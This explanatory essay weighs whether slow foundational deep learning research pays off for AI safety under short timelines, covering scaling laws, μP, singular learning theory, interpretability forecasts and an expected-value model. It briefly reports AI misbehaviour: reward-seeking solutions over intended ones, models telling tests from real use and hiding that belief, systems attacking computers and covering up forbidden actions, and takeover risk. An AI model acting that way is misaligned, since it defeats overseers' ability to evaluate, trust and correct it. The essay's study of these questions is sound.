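# Is slow foundational research on deep learning worth doing for AI safety if powerful AI may come soon?

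## What is foundational deep learning science, and why does its value for safety depend on timelines?

Deep learning science seeks general explanations and predictions of how neural networks learn and what they learn. Neural networks are the programs behind almost all current AI, including chatbots. Engineers have become very good at building them without a theory of why their methods work. Some researchers think such a theory would make powerful AI much easier to keep safe. They also expect developing it to take perhaps a decade or more, while some forecasters expect AI that transforms the world within a few years. Whether this research is worth doing therefore depends partly on its content and partly on how soon powerful AI arrives.

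### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain neurons. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on the result. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights are the network's main parameters, and the largest models are approaching trillions of them.

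Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A language model's basic exercise is to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A score called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and an algorithm called gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

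Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose and training does not change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by showing it examples of good answers or by rewarding outputs that they like.

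Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a developer can record every weight at every step of training, whereas most sciences can't observe their subject so completely. In their view, training is still too complex to predict because a vast number of weights change together, under the influence of data that nobody knows how to characterise.

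The training data also do not usually single out one result. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that many settings of the weights reach the same low loss. These settings can solve the training problem in quite different ways. Two models that perform equally well in training may therefore answer differently when given a question unlike anything in training, and the developer cannot tell from the loss which kind of model they have.

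OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of unintended behaviour. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Some months later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". A reward intended to encourage playful language had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, and the pattern had spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. GPT-5.5 was already in training when investigators found the cause, and it also overused the word. Less benign surprises also occur. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

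### What the science looks like so far

The best-known result is the neural scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its computing power grow. A common form of the law is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Researchers fit the constants to a series of small models and read off the loss of a much larger one before anyone pays to train it. The fitting is delicate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated the law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible at all. With 256 they got an accurate one.

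Deep learning science aims to explain regularities such as scaling laws as well as record them. Nobody has a general account of why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents, but Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give a partial one in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for the case where data are the bottleneck. They measured two properties of text: how fast the correlation between two words fades as the distance between them grows, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word. From these alone, with no constants left to fit, they predicted the exponent, and it closely matched the one they observed when training networks on two text collections.

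Loss is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably along a scaling law. According to the paper, performance on the other tasks sometimes gets worse with scale, sometimes shows no trend, and sometimes improves suddenly. A developer can therefore know a future model's loss quite precisely without knowing whether the model will be able to write a working cyberattack.

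Theory led more directly to a set of rules for carrying training settings from small models to large ones. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a big one, and a new search at full size is too expensive. Theorists studied what happens to training as a network's layers become infinitely wide. The learning rate can be written as $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{c}$. In the limit, some exponents $c$ make training diverge, and some make it have no effect. Of the rest, some keep the network's internal features fixed, while others let them develop during training. Most tasks require features that develop, and this determines how the learning rate should scale. The resulting rules are called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. *σTransfer* (2026) summarises a 2021 demonstration in which researchers tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings for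 one of 6.7 billion. The search cost about 7% as much as a single full training run.

Simon and colleagues concede that the theoretical argument for the recipe concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the recipe works at the widths people use. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) suggests that much of the benefit has a more ordinary source. One change to how the standard scheme handles the layer that turns words into numbers made that scheme transfer about as well as μP.

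Singular learning theory is more abstract, and closer to what worries safety researchers. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to describe mathematically how the geometry of the training problem shapes what is learned. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. Good solutions lie at the bottoms of basins, some much roomier than others. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how roomy a basin is. The volume of settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that $\lambda = d/2$ if the data pin down all $d$ parameters, and that every direction the data leave free lowers $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ means a simple solution, one that many neighbouring settings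 implement equally well.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to show how training could go wrong even with perfect data. Take a simple solution, and a more complex one whose loss is lower by $\Delta \ell$ and whose coefficient is higher by $\Delta \lambda$. An ideal statistical learner that has seen $n$ examples will, to a good approximation, prefer the simple solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta \lambda}{\Delta \ell}$$

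With invented values of 10 for $\Delta \lambda$ and 0.001 for $\Delta \ell$, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. If the complex solution is "do what the developers meant" and the simple one is "do what usually earns a good rating", a learner with fewer examples than that can settle on the wrong solution even though the right one fits the data better.

That is a proof of concept for an idealised Bayesian learner, and gradient descent is not one, though there is some evidence that the two behave alike. In a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, small networks first approached the solution with the lower coefficient and later moved to the one with the higher coefficient. Changes in $\lambda$ also coincide with recognisable stages in the training of small language models. But researchers have so far matched these changes to stages only after the fact, and *Understanding AI from the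 Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds no demonstration that anyone can predict such a stage before it occurs. It is also unclear whether the coefficient is more informative than simpler measures of how steeply the loss rises around a solution.

Simon and colleagues call much of this research *learning mechanics*, an emerging mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. Like the physics of gases, it describes averages over many parts and aims to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They see singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal.

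### How it might help with safety

Foundational science could help safety most directly through prediction. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most current alignment methods work by changing the training data, such as example answers or human ratings. The data shape structures inside the network, which produce its behaviour, but developers understand neither step well. A theory of both steps would let them predict what a dataset or reward will produce before they train on it. With such a theory, OpenAI might have caught the goblins in advance, and another company might catch a tendency to deceive. *Patterning* (2026) is an early attempt to connect training data with internal structure using singular learning theory.

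Sceptics reply that trial and error has brought AI this far and may be enough for safety too, or that networks are too complicated for any theory to be deep enough to make them safe. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the second objection may be right. They answer the first by comparing AI to the steam engine, as does Hoogland (2025) in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Tinkerers built the early engines without thermodynamics, and this worked well enough until operators raised pressures and temperatures and people died. Running the engines safely then required theory. The parallel is a fair reason to expect that theory will matter for AI at some point. But with steam engines the accidents came before the theory, and safety researchers hope to avoid that order with AI.

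A less direct route is through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers search trained networks for features (internal stand-ins for concepts) and the circuits that combine them. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will establish when these assumptions hold. If they fail, an inspector could clear a model after finding no feature for deception, even though the model represents deception in some other way.

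The science might also give regulators something to measure. Simon and colleagues argue that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory would identify the variables that matter. A boiler code can state a maximum pressure, but no one knows the corresponding quantity for an AI system's tendency to escape control. The existing candidates are far from adequate, because loss is a poor guide to specific abilities and $\lambda$ tracks complexity rather than danger. This seems the least developed of the hoped-for benefits.

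The same knowledge also helps companies build stronger models for less money, as μP already does. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance per unit of computing among their aims.

### Why the calendar matters

Much safety work produces useful results far sooner than foundational research. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. Tests of this kind examine a particular model and can affect a decision about it within weeks or months, so they can help even if powerful AI comes soon. But the *International AI Safety Report* warns that results before release do not reliably predict risk afterwards, and that models can now distinguish tests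 from real use more often than before. Tests also sample behaviour without explaining it, so two models with the same scores may still act differently in a new situation.

The *payoff lag* of a line of research is the time from starting it to using it to make real AI systems safer. For a pre-release test, the lag may be a few months. For deep learning science it is probably years, though people disagree about how many. More money can shorten the lag only so much, because some steps have to wait for others. Theorists first worked out how very wide networks with a single hidden layer can learn features, then extended the idea to networks of any depth, and only then had a recipe that engineers could try on a large language model. The *serial time* of such a chain of steps is the calendar time it needs no matter how many researchers are added.

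A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. Since nobody knows the date, it is best given as a probability distribution. The *deadline* is the moment after which a research result comes too late to affect whether powerful AI is safe. It can come before or after powerful AI arrives. A company might settle the design of a dangerous system a year before the system exists, so that later research could not change it. The deadline could also come later than the first very capable systems, if they can be controlled for long enough to leave time for corrections.

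Suppose a group starts a ten-year project today to develop a way to check, before a training run, whether a given body of data will produce a model that misleads its operators. Suppose also that in year three a company will deploy systems so capable that nobody can undo the damage if they mislead people. The method will then be ready seven years after the decision it could have informed. If the company instead deploys them in year fifteen, the same project, with the same staff and chance of success, leaves five years to use the method. A six-month testing project would finish before deployment in both cases.

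Three years of work on the ten-year project may still be useful. μP, for example, was useful without a complete theory of deep learning. But 30% of the work won't necessarily yield 30% of the benefit, and a half-finished check for deception could do harm if people trusted it. A project's *retained share* is the fraction of its finished value that it delivers if it is still unfinished at the deadline. A full calculation has to combine this share with the probability of each possible deadline.

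Defenders of slow research have three possible answers. First, the deadline may be late enough, if powerful AI takes longer than the shorter forecasts suggest or if the science matures faster than its critics expect. Second, governments or companies may postpone the deadline by pausing or slowing the development of the most capable systems. Third, the work may be finished by *automated researchers*, AI systems that can carry out research with little or no human direction. If they arrive some time before the deadline, they might complete in months what would have taken people years. Research done now would then be *seeding*, groundwork for these systems, and its value would depend on how much further or faster they got because of it.

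## How long would the science take to become useful for safety?

Deep learning science has to go through four steps before it makes a deployed AI system safer. First, researchers get a new result, such as a law describing one part of training. Enough of these results together form a mature theory, which explains and predicts training in general. Someone then uses the theory to build a safety method, such as a check that flags training data likely to produce a deceptive model. Finally, AI companies adopt the method.

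Forecasts of how long the research will take to become useful can seem contradictory because they refer to different milestones. Some theorists expect to need about ten years to develop the theory. The head of one AI company estimated five to ten years for a reliable way to inspect models. An estimate of 18 months that circulates in forum discussions covers only adoption.

### A decade to a theory

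Simon and colleagues base their ten-year forecast on five kinds of progress. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. They learn more by letting quantities such as width go to infinity, which led to μP. They have found simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws. They can separate the effects of several hyperparameters from the rest of training. And quite different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

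One of the empirical laws gives an idea of the distance between a result and a theory. Picture the loss near a solution as a valley with curvature $a$, so that at distance $x$ from the bottom the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$ above its minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the network from $x$ to

$$x' = (1 - \eta a)\,x$$

If the curvature $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so training should diverge. In real networks, the steepest curvature rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then levels off. This pattern is clearest when each step uses the whole dataset. Theorists can explain why training doesn't diverge at this point, but how the curvature affects what the network learns is still an open problem.

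It is one of ten problems that Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve within the next decade. Two others concern training: what makes a good optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether theorists can eliminate hyperparameters. Four foundational problems are to build a solvable model of learning that is both deep and nonlinear, describe the structure in natural data, test whether real networks approximate infinite ones, and predict the exponents of scaling laws.

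The remaining three have a clearer connection to safety. One is whether training favours simple functions, and in what sense of "simple". An answer would bear directly on the worry that a network might learn a simple wrong solution instead of a complex right one. Another is how to define a feature mathematically, so that people inspecting a model would know what they are looking for. The last is in what sense separately trained models learn similar internal representations. If the similarity is close enough, an inspection method that works on one model is more likely to work on another.

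None of the ten problems is itself a safety method, so solving all of them would still leave the later milestones to reach. It may also be hard to tell when some of them are solved, because a question like "What makes for a good optimizer?" has no clear test. Predicting a scaling exponent does have one, and Cagnetta and colleagues have already passed a version of it for the case where data are the bottleneck.

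Simon went a little further in an interview that Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, published alongside the paper. He expects today's pockets of understanding to grow and connect into "something resembling a comprehensive theory" in the next decade or so. But he does not expect a single end-to-end theory with simple guarantees, like the ones statisticians have for simpler models, "for a while". That is a significant concession, because safety is where people most want guarantees.

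The paper also contains a longer estimate. In response to critics who ask why decades of effort have not already produced a theory, Simon and colleagues say that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. How reassuring this is depends on the starting date. The field is already old if we count from the first mathematical models of neurons in the 1940s, but if we count from the early 2010s, when deep learning began to succeed in practice, three decades would end in the early 2040s. They have reasons to expect faster progress than in the past. Some regularities became visible only in the large models of the last few years, experiments are cheap and quick, and physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the effort. These are good reasons for optimism, but it is hard to derive an estimate of ten years from them.

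### Could a partial theory be useful sooner?

Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of large language models will take considerable time. Until then, they hope to rely on "local theories", which each explain one part of training. They count scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, some newer optimizers and a method of data attribution as examples already in use. Data attribution means working out which training examples influenced a model, which is useful for safety because an investigator could trace bad behavior to the data that caused it. The other examples mostly help companies train stronger models for less money.

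μP is useful here because its whole payoff lag is on record. Theorists took the first step, for networks with one hidden layer, in 2018. The large-scale demonstration followed in 2021, and Simon told Imbue that developers used the technique a lot around the era of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That makes about five years from theory to practice. But one could also start the count in 1994, when Radford Neal showed that an infinitely wide network with random weights reduces to a well-understood statistical object, and then the lag is almost three decades. μP also had advantages that a safety method may lack. Engineers could see at once whether it worked, and it saved them money.

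In *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical reply posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, the reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer says theorists have so far mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The reviewer counts rules for scaling hyperparameters as the one notable practical success, but says even these can be found by experiment or derived from very simple models. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that such academic theory had not helped them with large language models.

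This does not fit well with Simon's account of μP. Perhaps both are partly right, because Simon also said that the idea is now part of how people think about scaling, and an engineer who learns a rule as standard practice may not credit the theory behind it. Neither side offers a survey of what companies do.

The reviewer's other objection matters more for safety. Because learning mechanics deals with averages, the reviewer sees no hope that it will reveal the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone help audit one. A company about to release a model needs to know about that model. Simon and colleagues would mostly agree. They describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, interpretability as its biology and the study of a model's behaviour as its psychology, and they leave particular models to the latter two fields. Learning mechanics would help by establishing when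 the assumptions made in interpretability research hold. In the interview, Simon compared this to neuroscience, where atomic physics alone won't explain thought but is needed to explain why neurons fire.

Foundational research can reasonably be considered relevant to safety if it informs interpretability, but this route takes longer. Theorists would have to settle an assumption, and interpretability researchers would then have to rebuild their tools around the answer before anyone could use them to audit a model.

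In the discussion below the review, the reviewer pointed to much simpler theoretical work that had proved useful. Researchers used toy models to study superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have neurons. That work led to sparse autoencoders, which separate the mixed concepts, and at least one leading company uses variants of them in production. So the example counts against elaborate mathematics more than against foundational research in general. A few days later, the reviewer learned from further reading that μP grew out of years of cumulative work and made predictions that held up in practice. The reviewer conceded having judged the field a bit too harshly but still had doubts about a full theory.

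### Five to ten years to a reliable inspection method

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he wanted interpretability to provide a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. On the trajectory at the time, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability achieving this within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these figures, the scan could come three to nine years after the systems for which it is most needed. Amodei hoped that a lead over China would let democracies gain some of the missing time.

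Anthropic set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei's own forecast was much slower. His optimism came from recent breakthroughs. Within about a year, researchers had learned to identify millions of concepts inside a model and to trace some of the steps by which it reached an answer. But while they had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, they thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

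By late 2026, Anthropic had made progress in using a model's internal activity to check its safety. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two language models. One turns a snapshot of a network's internal activity into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the original activity. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool did better than the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Training does not directly reward true explanations, however, so the researchers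 checked their audit findings with other methods.

Interpretability has also become a routine part of Anthropic's testing. According to the October 2026 update of the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, all its recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, contain interpretability evidence. Validating these methods has gone less well. In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic promised to test its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models as part of an alignment goal due on October 1. According to the October update, the company ran tests with such models, but less extensively than it had intended, and retired the goal in its current form.

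Nobody can count the problems that a tool missed in an ordinary model, so testing whether it finds them "reliably" takes a model with a planted fault, where the testers know what there is to find. Amodei described one such test, in which several teams found the fault and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But a handful of successes can't establish a detection rate for "most model problems".

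Results outside the flagship audits are also mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons in openly available models could serve as ready-made safety tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Such tools are useful, but Anthropic would need a big improvement during 2027 to meet its goal.

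None of this work needed a mature theory of training. The tool that describes internal activity in words was made by training two more networks, which did not require knowing why training works. Amodei's forecast therefore can't be used to estimate how long deep learning science would take to become useful for safety. The theory will have less to contribute to auditing if inspection tools become reliable by the early 2030s without it. It will be more useful if progress on those tools stalls because nobody can say what a feature is or whether a search has missed any.

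The research trend behind the forecast has also changed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. It now picks problems that directly stand in the way of a good outcome from much more capable AI, and measures its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

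Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a weaker check. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. The team is keeping some basic science of how models think and generalise, so the change of direction is not evidence that full understanding is impossible. It does suggest that two of the best-placed teams currently see more value in quick results. The long-term agenda will probably take longer with fewer people working on it.

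### Eighteen months to adoption

Once a method exists, a company still has to put it to use. A participant in an online discussion of alignment timelines estimated that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months to implement the best current idea, run some basic tests and deploy it. This is only a rule of thumb. Another participant objected that the delay isn't fixed, because engineers could make it a priority to shorten it if powerful AI is close.

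Research can become useful sooner when its inventors and users work for the same company. Anthropic used its text-producing tool in a real audit before publishing the method. Academic theorists have a harder task because a company must first notice their work, reproduce it on its own models and come to trust it.

The method must also add something to what the company already does. As part of its alignment goal, Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses to refine Claude against its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A theory-based check of training data is one of the main hoped-for results of deep learning science, but it would have to find problems that existing reviews miss to stay in use.

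### How much weight the estimates can bear

| What the estimate covers | Estimate | Who gives it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial theories in practical use | Already happening | Simon and colleagues | Examples, mostly from making training cheaper |
| Ten open problems of a mature theory | Within a decade, so by about 2036 | Simon and colleagues | Judgement based on recent progress |
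| Reliable inspection of advanced models | 2030 to 2035 | Amodei | Breakthroughs in the year before April 2025 |
| Safety impact of near-term interpretability | Immediate, or 6 to 18 months | Lindsey | One team's choice of projects |
| Adoption of an existing idea | About 18 months | A forum participant | Rule of thumb |

The table has no entry for the step from a mature theory to a safety method based on it. Simon and colleagues do not estimate how long that step would take, and Amodei's forecast does not include it, so any total requires a guess. Suppose the theory is ready in April 2036, researchers need three more years to build a method on it, and adoption takes another 18 months. Companies would then be using the method in October 2040, almost 14 years from now. If researchers developed the method alongside the theory, it could be in use by late 2037. A local theory that moved as fast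 as μP might reach practice in about five years, while a science that developed at the usual historical pace could take several decades.

The people making the forecasts know their subjects well, but they aren't neutral. The learning mechanics paper, written mostly by people who had recently finished doctorates, is partly an invitation to join the field. Amodei can see unpublished results, but he was also recruiting researchers and arguing for more investment in interpretability. Neither forecast includes a probability distribution, and people who have chosen to work on a problem tend to be optimistic about solving it. Ten years seems a somewhat hopeful central guess for the theory, with some chance that it takes much longer.

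The forecasts could instead be too pessimistic if AI speeds up the research. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that include AI itself. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, but they do not estimate how much sooner this collaboration would solve their open problems.

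Any estimate of how long the research would take to become useful also assumes that it will become useful. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, is enthusiastic about the research and thinks it could transform how people build AI. But he also said in the interview that all this theory might make things 10% more efficient, "and that's the cap".

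## What happens to the expected value when timelines shorten?

A project that needs ten years helps with safety only if the deadline is more than ten years away, or if some of the work is useful before the project ends. Forecasts of AI progress give an idea of how likely a late deadline is, but forecasters predict different events, and few of these are the deadline itself.

### Forecasts and the events they refer to

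In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Many plans for making AI go well need to pay off before then, so its arrival is close to the deadline for safety research. Ord's median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after he wrote the essay.

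Ord compares his forecast with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by the end of that year. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ended after 2050. Ord also cites a slower forecast from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

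Kokotajlo's numbers are out of date. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project revise their forecasts every few months. These forecasts are often for the arrival of what they call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By August, his median was November 2027 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

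Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a bigger revision in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

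Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Even the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues had in August implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now infer.

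That is a lot of weight to put on one report. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, but some of these also use Anthropic's figures and so are not fully independent support.

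OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's goal, not its forecast, for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. The company announced in September that it had reached its earlier goal of a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. An automated researcher might itself make powerful AI arrive sooner.

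Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be about as able to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). The following week, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The takeover risk is lower because very powerful AI might arrive and not take over. The one in three figure is more relevant to research that has to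 be ready before such AI exists.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower transformation and give no date. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change more slowly and limit how fast society changes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

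Only part of this argument suggests that safety researchers have more time. If hospitals and law firms take a decade to adopt AI, the economy will change later, but an AI company could still have a dangerous system before then. If AI remains poor at open-ended research, however, companies can't hand their research over to it, and the systems that worry Christiano will probably take longer to build.

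Recent forecasts give some support to the shorter timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best record in geopolitics underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, which AI agents had found. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, which is roughly what Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

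### A formula for expected value

Let $V$ be the value of a project if it is finished in time, and $P$ the probability that the deadline falls after the payoff lag. If the deadline comes first, the unfinished project still delivers its retained share, $s$, of that value. The expected value is then

$$E = V \times [P + s\,(1 - P)]$$

$V$ has to allow for the chance that the research fails for reasons other than lack of time. In the simplest case, an unfinished project is worth nothing ($s = 0$), and the formula reduces to $V \times P$.

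Suppose a funder can support either a fast project, which takes 2 years and is worth 1, or a slow one, which takes 10 years and is worth 5. The deadline will come in 3, 8 or 20 years. The table shows what each project delivers by each deadline, under an "early" and a "late" forecast.

| Deadline | Early forecast | Late forecast | Fast project delivers | Slow project delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
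| 3 years | 50% | 15% | 1 | 0 |
| 8 years | 30% | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 20 years | 20% | 60% | 1 | 5 |
| **Expected value, early forecast** | | | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| **Expected value, late forecast** | | | **1.0** | **3.0** |

The fast project finishes before every deadline, so it is always worth 1. The slow project finishes only before the deadline at 20 years. On the early forecast it is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the funder has no reason to prefer either project. On the late forecast it is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. More generally, with $s = 0$, the slow project is the better choice when

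$$\frac{V_{\text{slow}}}{V_{\text{fast}}} > \frac{P_{\text{fast}}}{P_{\text{slow}}}$$

Shorter timelines don't always favour fast work. The slow project takes ten years, so its value depends only on the probability of a deadline more than ten years away. If the funder moves 20 percentage points of the early forecast from the deadline at 8 years to a new one at 1 year, the slow project is still worth 1.0. The fast project's value drops to 0.8, because it now has a 20% chance of coming too late. If the funder instead moves 10 points from 20 years to 8, the fast project loses nothing and the slow one loses half its value.

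A median is therefore a poor guide to the value of slow research. In the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, Lifland's median was January 2030, about two years after Kokotajlo's. But Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the milestone would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. If research had to be finished before this milestone, a ten-year project would have less than a 10% chance of finishing in time under Kokotajlo's forecast, and possibly a much higher chance under Lifland's.

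The formula can also favor the slow project under a forecast from a well-known believer in short timelines. In March, Kokotajlo forecast when AI will be as good as top experts. Ord divides that forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A two-year project that starts now would end in December 2028, just before the current term does, and have about a 72% chance of being in time. A ten-year project would end in December 2036, also just before a change of term, and have about a 24% chance. If this event is the deadline, the fast project is worth 0.72 and the slow one 1.2. The slow project comes out ahead because the forecast leaves a reasonable chance that such AI will arrive after the project ends.

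On that forecast, slow work has to be worth three times as much as fast work to break even. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI comes after 2036 at more than half, so on his forecast slow work breaks even at less than twice the value of fast work. The figure of 5 in the example is invented. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how much more valuable a theory of deep learning would be than two years of better testing, so a funder can use the calculation only to work out how large that advantage must be.

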